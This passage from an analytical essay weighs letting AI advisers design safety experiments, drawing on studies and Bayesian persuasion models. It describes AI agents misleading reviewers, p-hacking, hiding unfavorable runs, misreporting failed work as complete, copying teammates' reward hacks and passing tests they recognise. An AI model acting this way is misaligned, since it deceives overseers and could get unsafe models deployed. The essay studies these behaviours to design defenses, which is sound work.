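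The models have weaknesses that matter for an adviser. They were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, experts in the strongest human runs first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The models also relied on known methods. Among 540 final submissions from 18 models, Jaffe and Sherburn found many that combined or adapted published techniques but none with a newly invented component. Such an adviser may be very good at finding familiar kinds of fault but much worse at thinking of new ones.

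*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides weaker evidence for delegation. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better choices than the experiments the models had written down first.

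This suggests a division of labor. If AI systems are good at proposing experiments but not clearly good at ranking them, a decision-maker could let the adviser write the proposals and then choose among them herself, or at random. She would lose little of its help, and it would lose much of its control over which experiments she sees. (It could still leave a damaging experiment off its list of proposals.)

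### Agents that repair alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from August 2026, is closer to safety research. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method, and write a short paper about it before seeing any result. It would then train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, send it for scoring, and post the result for the other agents to build on.

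The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behavior a method closes. It is a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that doesn't improve on one of them scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark.

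For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The contest was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The humans could not see how their ideas scored and then revise them, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. It shows that easily repeated trial and error can beat a single expert guess, but not that the agents have better judgment.

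In a second, more useful comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Supporters of delegation can point out that human guidance did not improve results. But it also did no measurable harm, so a developer that wants people to set the direction may not have to give up much performance.

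The study also included a test closer to real development work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise would raise its score. In 10, an agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

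That is a low rate, but the agents worked under several of the defenses that full delegation would remove. People had set the benchmarks and the scoring rule in advance, a monitor had to approve the code, and the agents could not read the hidden test data. The study is strong evidence for letting AI systems design treatments for known faults, but it provides much less evidence about letting them design the tests used to decide whether a treatment has worked.

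### What each defense does to research speed

Suppose a safety project would take 100 days without AI. People still have to spend ten of those days choosing the question, reading the results and making the decision. AI does the other 90 days of work ten times faster, in 9 days. The project now takes 19 days, so it is about 5.3 times faster overall.

If people keep the work that took a share h of the original time and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole project runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. When h is 10%, even infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than ten times faster.

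The next table adds one defense at a time to the 19-day project. The factor of 2.3 comes from TasteVal, and the other assumptions are rough guesses for comparison.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser designs everything | nothing added | 19 days | 5.3 |
| Rule fixed in advance | one day to write, shared by ten projects | 19.1 days | 5.2 |
| Required test | two days to run | 21 days | 4.8 |
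| Another AI system repeats all the AI work | nine more days | 28 days | 3.6 |
| People choose every experiment | AI work takes 2.3 times as long | 30.7 days | 3.3 |
| Approved list that lacks a test the project needs | 20 days to validate the test | 39 days | 2.6 |
| People repeat all the AI work | 90 more days | 109 days | 0.9 |

A rule fixed in advance adds almost no work per decision, because the developer writes it once. Meeting the rule may take more work, especially if it sets a high threshold. A limit on how many models the adviser may submit can even save time, because it reduces the number of tests.

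A required test takes time to run, but it often doesn't have to delay the project. If the test can run while the adviser does other work, the project still takes 19 days and the developer's only extra cost is the chips.

Replication adds a lot of time when it happens in sequence, and if people did all of it, the project would take longer than if the developer had never used AI. A second AI team working in parallel with the first would add no days. Repeating a run would cost about $282 at TasteVal's prices, so money is not much of an obstacle either. Finding a second system that doesn't share the first one's blind spots is harder.

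The row in which people choose every experiment is probably too favorable to them. It leaves out the time they spend thinking, and the factor of 2.3 compares Opus 5.5 with the best expert on each task, not a typical one. But the row also assumes that an advantage on TasteVal would carry over to safety research, which nobody has shown.

An approved list can leave out a test that the project needs, and this is easy to overlook. The table's 39-day figure holds only if someone notices the missing test and takes the time to validate it. If nobody thinks of the test, the project finishes in 19 days, apparently on schedule, and may reach the wrong answer. A developer can add up the hours it spends on required tests and replication, but not the experiments that nobody proposed because the list ruled them out.

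The case against slow defenses gets stronger as AI gets faster. If AI did its share of the work a hundred times faster, the project would take 10.9 days. A two-day test would then lengthen it by 18%, compared with 11% for the 19-day project. An outside investigation that took eleven weeks (about 55 working days), as METR's did at Anthropic, would lengthen the 19-day project to 74 days and reduce its speed-up to 1.4.

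### Experiments without a known score

Every TasteVal task has a score that shows whether an experiment helped, but safety decisions usually have no such score. A developer can measure how often a model deceives users in a fixed set of conversations, but has no score for how well those conversations predict its behavior after release.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by withholding it on four of their tasks. The models had to work out their own ways to measure progress, and their advantage fell by about half. Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the score, so the lower figures are unfair to the models. People might well lose just as much without it.

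Even in this harder version, Jaffe and Sherburn had a hidden score they could use afterwards to see who had done well. In much of safety research, the only standard is the opinion of other researchers. Anthropic used such opinions to build TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, the task is to pick the better proposal. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower, because Anthropic chose pairs on which people tended to agree.

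If experts often disagree about which of two experiments is better, a decision-maker will find it hard to tell a slanted choice from a merely debatable one, or to check whether the adviser is as skilled as TasteVal suggests. This weakens the case for delegation on questions that people don't know how to answer, which is where she would most like to rely on it. But it also weakens the case for having people design the experiments, since her own judgment on those questions is no easier to check.

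A more serious problem is that skill at choosing experiments also helps a biased adviser. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the experiments' descriptions and earlier results. They estimate that models have already closed half the gap in accuracy between naively guessing that a score will be the same as last time and the best that random noise allows. Such predictions can help a well-meaning adviser skip experiments that would teach nobody anything, but a biased adviser can use them to skip the tests it expects a model to fail. TasteVal measures how well a model pursues the goal it has been given, so a high multiplier is not evidence that an adviser shares the decision-maker's goal.

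### Defending only the decisions that are hard to reverse

A developer can defend some decisions and not others. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the 19-day project involves twenty decisions and that defending each one takes two days. Defending all twenty would stretch the project to 59 days and reduce the speed-up from 5.3 to 1.7. If only one decision is hard to reverse and the developer defends only that one, the project takes 21 days and the speed-up is still 4.8.

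Most research choices are easy to reverse. If an adviser picks a poor training method, the developer loses some computing time and tries another. But publishing a model's weights can't be undone, and it may be hard to withdraw a model once millions of people use it or once it has helped train its successor.

The weakness of this compromise is that the adviser's choices in the nineteen undefended decisions may determine what evidence exists for the twentieth. If the adviser has tested only conversations, there will be no results on long tasks. The defense for the final decision should therefore bring in new evidence, such as a required test on the finished model, and not just a stricter reading of the adviser's results. Someone other than the adviser also has to decide which decisions are hard to reverse. Otherwise, the adviser could avoid the defenses by describing a major release as a routine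 experiment.

For the few decisions that do get a defense, a developer will want to know what it loses by the delay. Anthropic, for example, recently delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down enough to get through the present period safely, although he considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the time will go mainly into better security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

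The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect on capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

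These two views are compatible. Six weeks is about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its rivals, but postponing one training run matters little to AI progress as a whole if the researchers keep working. Anthropic gave up more than either figure shows, because it also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

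Delaying the research itself slows progress more. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that if this wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is larger than that of the six-week postponement because the wait recurs with every new model. It is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

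Many people in AI safety would count slower progress in capabilities as a benefit, so these estimates don't measure only losses. But they do suggest how to design a defense that delays research very little. If a developer spends two weeks testing a finished model before release, and its researchers keep working with the previous one, the developer loses two weeks of sales and very little research. If it makes its safety researchers wait two weeks for approval of each experiment, it loses most of the speed it wanted from an AI adviser.

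## Whether AI advisers slant the experiments they choose

So far, the adviser in the running example has usually chosen its tests to get models deployed. A real AI adviser might choose the same tests for other reasons, and whether a defense works may depend on the reason.

### Three accounts of a misleading experiment

Suppose an adviser proposes the conversation test, which passes the three safe models and the three saboteurs. The adviser may want the models deployed and know that the saboteurs will pass. Or training may have rewarded it for proposing plans that reviewers approved. If reviewers liked quick plans with clear results, the adviser learned to propose conversations, whether or not anyone then deploys the model. It may also have made an honest mistake because it never thought of sabotage on long tasks.

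The adviser's report is the same in each case, and accuracy is 0.70. The difference appears when the decision-maker adds a defense:

| Defense | Adviser aims at deployment | Adviser proposes what reviewers like | Adviser is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Promise to deploy only at a posterior of 0.9 | 0.967 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Require a long-task test | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
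| Require a long-task test and a conversation test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The promise improves the test only if the adviser cares about deployment. A mistaken adviser already thinks its test is good enough, and an adviser that seeks approval will keep proposing what reviewers like unless the reviewers start judging plans by the threshold. Fees have the same weakness, because an adviser that mistakes saboteurs for safe models will pay to submit them.

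If the decision-maker requires a long-task test, that test exposes the saboteurs. A mistaken or approval-seeking adviser still adds its conversation test, and together the two tests expose every unsafe model. But an adviser that aims at deployment switches to a test that three of the four deceivers pass, so accuracy is 0.70 again. Against that adviser, the decision-maker has to require both the long-task test and the conversation test. A second team that designs its own tests can help in all three cases, provided it doesn't share the adviser's blind spot.

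A developer can check which account is true by changing one thing at a time. If the adviser is trying to bring about a particular decision, its tests should change when it has reason to favor a different one. If it seeks approval, its tests should change with the reviewers' tastes. If it is mistaken, its tests should improve when it learns more about how models fail.

### Misleading assessments without scheming

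*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that safety assessments could be misleading even if AI agents aren't scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The argument is based on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how relevant a test is or which research directions are worth pursuing. Humans make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot.

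One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an adviser drafts 100 experiments, of which 50 are sound, 45 have flaws that reviewers notice and 5 have flaws that they miss. Reviewers reject the 45, so 5 of the 55 experiments they approve, or 9%, are flawed. If training then eliminates the visible flaws, 9% of approved experiments are still flawed, but reviewers no longer find any flaws and may conclude that there are none.

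The approved experiments get worse if reviewers prefer flawed work, for instance because a flaw makes a result look cleaner. Suppose reviewers approve every experiment with a hidden flaw but only half of the sound ones, and each round of training shifts the drafts in proportion to approval. The flawed share of drafts then rises from 9% to 17% after one round and 44% after three. The harm from optimization pressure therefore depends on what reviewers prefer, which a developer can measure by planting flaws in some experiments and seeing which ones reviewers approve.

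AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer may not think to check file names. But people are unlikely to make the same mistake, so an experiment they design separately has a good chance of exposing it.

Correlated outputs are harder to handle. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all suggest a model is not scheming but share an assumption. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's experiment clears every model that isn't scheming and half of those that are. If the ten results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten experiments clear every model, the probability is about 9%. Each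 paper may be correct on its own terms, but an assessment that treats the results as independent understates the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 90. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the decision-maker then has to trust the agent's selection.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated to pass an automated check, compared with 94% when the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. These agents were working on tasks, not choosing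 experiments, but the result is a good reason to keep an AI replicator from seeing the adviser's work until the replicator has designed its own tests.

In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may not happen in alignment research, because a developer that trusts an overly optimistic assessment may release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

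Bowkis and colleagues' comparison with people is the least certain part of their argument. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten published alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers checked, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. So people may not be catching many of each other's errors either. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. Their case is strongest for future systems that design their own measures of safety, because a hidden flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it.

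### Choosing tests and analyses

The most direct evidence that AI systems slant their choice of tests comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They studied two systems that carry out whole research projects, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. So that neither system would know the task from training, they invented one (sorting sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule) and built 20 benchmarks for it at five levels of difficulty. They gave the benchmarks coded names, shuffled them, and asked each system to choose four to evaluate its own method. Some prompts also listed the best existing score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

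When The AI Scientist saw these scores, it made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it did not see them. The share from the two hardest levels fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. The system slanted its choice of experiments before any result existed, though the reason is unclear. It may have chosen high-scoring benchmarks to make its method look good, or because it took a high score as a sign that a benchmark was well established.

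Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list 82.4% of the time, regardless of which benchmarks they were, and 79.6% of the time without the scores. This looks like carelessness, but it would let whoever orders the list steer the research.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems decide which results to report. They took five finished versions of a project and reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst results in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that version 49% of the time with the reversed scores and never with the real ones. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. This bias affects which results the systems report, not which experiments they run. Both systems ran on models that are now old.

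In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found a strong bias in how current models choose an analysis. They gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding." An analysis fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate was 98%.

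To see how such a search could affect a decision, suppose unsafe models pass the adviser's test at these rates and safe models always pass. A decision-maker who believes that only 5% of unsafe models pass deploys every model that passes. Her accuracy is 0.62 at Opus 5.5's rate and 0.38 at GPT-6.1-Sol's, but she thinks it is 0.965.

Gunsilius and colleagues can estimate the bias because an agent, unlike a person, can start again without remembering what it did. They rerun the agent on parts of the data and divide how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favorable by how often it picks that analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio corrects for the selection. In one application, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search but still had a ratio of 2.42, which raises a p-value of 0.05 to about 0.12. In another, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the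 same analysis every time, so its p-value needed no correction. The agents were inconsistent, and some strongly favored analyses with favorable results while claiming that they did not.

The agents in the simulations were doing what the prompt asked, so the 54% and 88% fit the approval account better than a hidden aim. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes something similar at work, where users wanted positive results from product trials and an agent in some sessions suggested dropping the readings from unfavorable days. An adviser could make similar suggestions to a safety team under pressure to launch, even if no one had trained it to favor deployment.

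The wording of the request doesn't always change the analysis, though. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to look for the defensible result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, changes small enough to be due to chance. But the first agent reversed its overall conclusion about the hypothesis. A decision-maker would therefore be safer reading the estimates herself than reading only the agent's conclusion.

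There is also evidence that agents will report negative findings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects. Seven of eleven people expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the agents dropped their initial marketable claims in favor of negative findings. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. Two projects are too few to establish how often agents report selectively, but they show that agents don't always do so.

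### Lucky results and honest mistakes

An agent that runs many similar experiments and keeps the best will often keep one that did well by chance. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes Owen's InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the improvement remained once Owen removed the selection. This is selective reporting, and it is unlikely to be an honest mistake because the agents knew what they were leaving out.

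In other cases, the agents seem to have misled themselves. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of earlier agent runs, including attempts to train a small language model faster and to improve chip designs. Of the experiments the agents called improvements, only 16% in the training task and 29% in chip design had beaten the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements in the training task and 52% in chip design. An agent that wanted only to mislead others would have no reason to base its own next experiment on a false result. In chip design, the agents' verdicts were not very informative, since 20% of the experiments they called failures were also real improvements.

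People who select from noisy results have the same problem. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified agents came out ahead in an initial comparison. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10 percentage points, and none passed the test for a real improvement.

Testing on new tasks exposes this kind of error, but repeating the original experiment may not. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that if someone chose a setup for its result, rerunning it on the same model may give the same result.

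### Cheating, reward and persuasion

Other studies examine an AI system's motives or abilities but don't involve a choice of experiments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, come closest to testing the approval account. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader (the automated process that scores a model in training) rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

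Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model more responsive to its beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

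An adviser like the late version would probably propose the experiments it predicted its grader would reward. That is a danger if the grader favors reassuring results, but it also lets the developer influence the adviser. Rewarding informative experiments might work well if the grader can recognize them.

Cheating rates are a less useful guide. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато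 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Yet when Gunsilius and colleagues asked the same model for a compelling finding, it reported a false one 54% of the time. Both figures can be right because choosing a favorable analysis may not break any rule. A developer that picks an adviser for its low cheating rate may therefore still get slanted experiments.

False reports are a separate problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This is close to the 2.4% of methods that involved cheating in the study of automated alignment researchers. The rate is much higher when the work has failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of scientific tasks in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

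Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their tests on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model but left out the choice of experiment. One language model wrote messages supporting a claim, and another gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 moved the other model's opinion by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. Rewarding a small model for persuasion through reinforcement learning made it more persuasive, raising its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

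*Information Bargaining* (2025) uses a setup closer to the original game. Of the five language models it tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that closely matched the theory in settings where the right answer was known. Models that are now more than a year old could therefore work out how to exploit a decision-maker when given that goal. These results don't show whether an adviser would adopt such a goal by itself.

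### Should developers assume strategic behavior?

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests of advanced AI will stop being informative unless their designers allow for systems that understand their situation and plan around it. In their example, a coding assistant starts with a 50% chance of being misaligned and then passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on 1% of tasks whether or not it was being tested, the probability that this one was misaligned would fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognize tests and behaved well only during them, the probability would still be 50%.

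An AI adviser could slant its choice of experiments without having intentions. Kovařík and colleagues describe digital organisms whose designers tried to eliminate fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. Training could similarly lead an adviser to choose tests as if it were trying to bring about a particular decision, which would do as much damage as if it really were trying.

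The evidence on current systems is more mixed than this argument might suggest. Some agents chose tests by their position in a list, and others built on their own false results. But Kovařík and colleagues' claim is about how to design tests, and a safety test has to work against the next model as well as the current one.

When a developer is deciding what a test must withstand, it is cautious to assume that the adviser will behave strategically. The same assumption is risky when the developer is relying on an incentive, because the adviser may ignore every reward.

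### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies let a model choose among tests of known accuracy and then measured how good the resulting decisions were. A developer could do this with the five tests from the longest approved list in the running example, which are right 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The model would pick one test, and a simple program would apply Bayes' rule to the result to decide whether to deploy. Since the program never misreads a result, any loss of accuracy comes from the choice of test.

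The experimenters would then vary what the model expects a reward for:

| What earns the reward | Test the model should pick if it pursues the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A correct decision | 100% | 1.00 |
| Deployment | 70% | 0.70 |
| Holding back | 60%, because a pass never leads to deployment | 0.70 |
| Approval from reviewers who like short tests | whichever test is short | 0.82 on average |

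In the last row, one test on each list, chosen at random, is the short one. A model that picked tests at random would also reach 0.82, so the experimenters would have to check whether the tested model's choices follow the label. They should also shuffle the list, given how Agent Laboratory behaves, and make every test cost the same.

The slant is the difference in accuracy between a model that expects a reward for correct decisions and one that expects a reward for deployment. If accuracy is equally low either way, the model is probably making mistakes. To check, the experimenters could state each test's accuracy in half the runs and only describe the tests in the other half. A mistaken model should do better when it sees the figures, while a model that aims at deployment should use them to find the 70% test.

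The reward shouldn't appear only in the prompt, because the model might then just follow instructions or recognize the setup as a test. Training the model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, would make it more likely that the model acts on the belief. With about 390 runs per condition, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the model picks a given test.

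The same setup can test the defenses. If the program announces that it will deploy only at a posterior of 0.9 or above, a model that seeks deployment should switch from the 70% test to the perfect one, because a pass on any other test would leave the posterior below 0.9. If the model keeps choosing the 70% test, the developer shouldn't count on announced thresholds to improve that adviser's experiments.

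## Whether the decision-maker sees every experiment that was run

In that proposed experiment, the model picks one test and the program receives its result. In practice, an AI adviser could run a test many times and report only the favorable results. Every reported result would be genuine, but most of the defenses described so far would weaken, because they assume that the decision-maker knows which experiments were run.

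Suppose a test passes every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones, with independent errors from one run to the next. If the test is run once and the model passes, the decision-maker's posterior for "safe" is 0.68, so she deploys. Her overall accuracy, counting both passes and failures, is 0.86. If the adviser can run the test five times and show her a single pass, an unsafe model will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67.

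| Runs | Unsafe models that pass at least once | Accuracy if she assumes one run | Accuracy if she knows the number but sees only one pass | Accuracy if she sees every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the adviser runs the test five times and reports only one pass, a decision-maker who doesn't know about the other runs does much worse than if she had ignored the adviser. If she knows there were five runs, the reported pass raises her posterior probability that the model is safe only to 0.39, so she holds back every model and is right 70% of the time. If she saw all five results, she would almost never be wrong, because an unsafe model passes five times in a row only about three times in ten thousand.

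She can also insist on seeing five passes, but only if she knows that the adviser had time for exactly five runs. A safe model can always produce five passes, so she can treat a missing result as a fail.

The adviser can select among analyses of a single dataset in the same way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given different personas reached divergent, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analyzed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams of different ideologies. Many of these analyses were individually defensible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that at this scale it is easy to pick a favorable run, or to keep running analyses until one is favorable.

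### Persuasion without commitment

In the original persuasion game, the adviser commits to one public experiment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) removes that assumption. Chance determines how many experiments the adviser can run, and only the adviser knows the number. The adviser designs the experiments, sees the results and can show the decision-maker any subset of them, but it can't forge a result.

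Arieli and Stewart prove that such an adviser can still do as well as if it were fully bound, under two conditions. The adviser must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the decision-maker must have some justifiable response that the adviser never prefers to the decisions it was aiming for. If the adviser always wants deployment, not deploying is such a response.

In the running example, suppose that after each run there is an even chance that the adviser has time for another. It chooses a test that passes every safe model and 3 in 11 unsafe ones, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the decision-maker one pass if it gets any. Averaged over the possible numbers of runs, 3 in 7 unsafe models pass at least once. If she took that pass at face value, her posterior that the model is safe would be 0.61, but she allows for hidden runs, so it is exactly 0.5. She deploys 60% of models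 and her accuracy is 0.70, just as in the original game, because the adviser's stricter test offsets her allowance for hidden runs.

The first condition matters here. If the adviser has no time for any test in one case out of ten, it has no results to show for some safe models, and the decision-maker does not deploy them. The adviser can then get at most 54% of models deployed. Her accuracy is still 0.70, because she deploys fewer unsafe models but now refuses some safe ones.

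So hidden runs don't necessarily hurt a decision-maker who reasons perfectly and knows how many runs to expect, but few real decision-makers know that number. The adviser's old test passes 3 in 7 unsafe models. If the adviser runs it five times while she believes there was one run, 94% of unsafe models pass at least once and her accuracy falls to 0.34.

### When the adviser may be hiding proof

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a result less favorable to the adviser. Their adviser runs one experiment in public, then may run others in private and show only some of the results. They find that the adviser can't get its full persuasion payoff if the decision-maker is both uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the adviser can run and facing an adviser who would be tempted to reveal more after its best public experiment.

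The adviser has no such temptation in the running example. After a pass, the decision-maker already deploys the model, so proving it safe would gain the adviser nothing. After a fail, the model is certainly unsafe. Under both papers' assumptions, the adviser can therefore get 60% of models deployed.

They differ when the decision-maker has more options. Suppose she can hold a model back, give it a restricted release or give it a full release, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the adviser. She chooses a restricted release if her posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 1/3, and a full release if it is at least 2/3. With a prior of 0.3, three models in ten are safe. The adviser's best public test passes all three, along with six of the seven unsafe ones. Her posterior after a pass is 1/3, so nine models in ten get a restricted release and the adviser averages 1.8 per model.

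The adviser's original plan fails if there is also an even chance that it can run one perfect test in private. If that test showed the model was safe, the adviser would disclose the proof and get a full release. Otherwise it would say nothing and hope to keep the restricted release. The decision-maker therefore has to treat silence as evidence that the model is unsafe. Of the nine models that passed the public test, an average of 1.5 safe ones would come with proof, leaving 1.5 safe models and six unsafe ones without it. Her posterior probability that a model without proof is safe is 0.2, so she holds those models back. By the formula that Dai and colleagues derive for examples like this one, the adviser can now average at most 1.575, losing a quarter of what it gained by persuading her instead of revealing everything.

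In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the adviser would still get 1.8. The results differ because of what the decision-maker may believe when she sees something unexpected. Arieli and Stewart let her believe anything, even that a model is unsafe when the adviser has just proved it safe. An adviser that expects this reaction never shows the proof, so its silence doesn't suggest that the model is unsafe. Dai and colleagues don't let her believe anything the evidence rules out. Arieli and Stewart prove that their result also holds under a requirement of this kind if she can always justify a response that deters the adviser from showing unexpected evidence. In the three-option example she can't, because the only sensible response to proof of safety is a full release.

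Dai and colleagues' assumption is more realistic when the evidence is conclusive. Choosing between the two assumptions is harder when no test is conclusive, as in most safety testing. A surprisingly good result may then mean that the adviser ran many tests and hid the rest, so a sceptical decision-maker could reasonably give it little weight.

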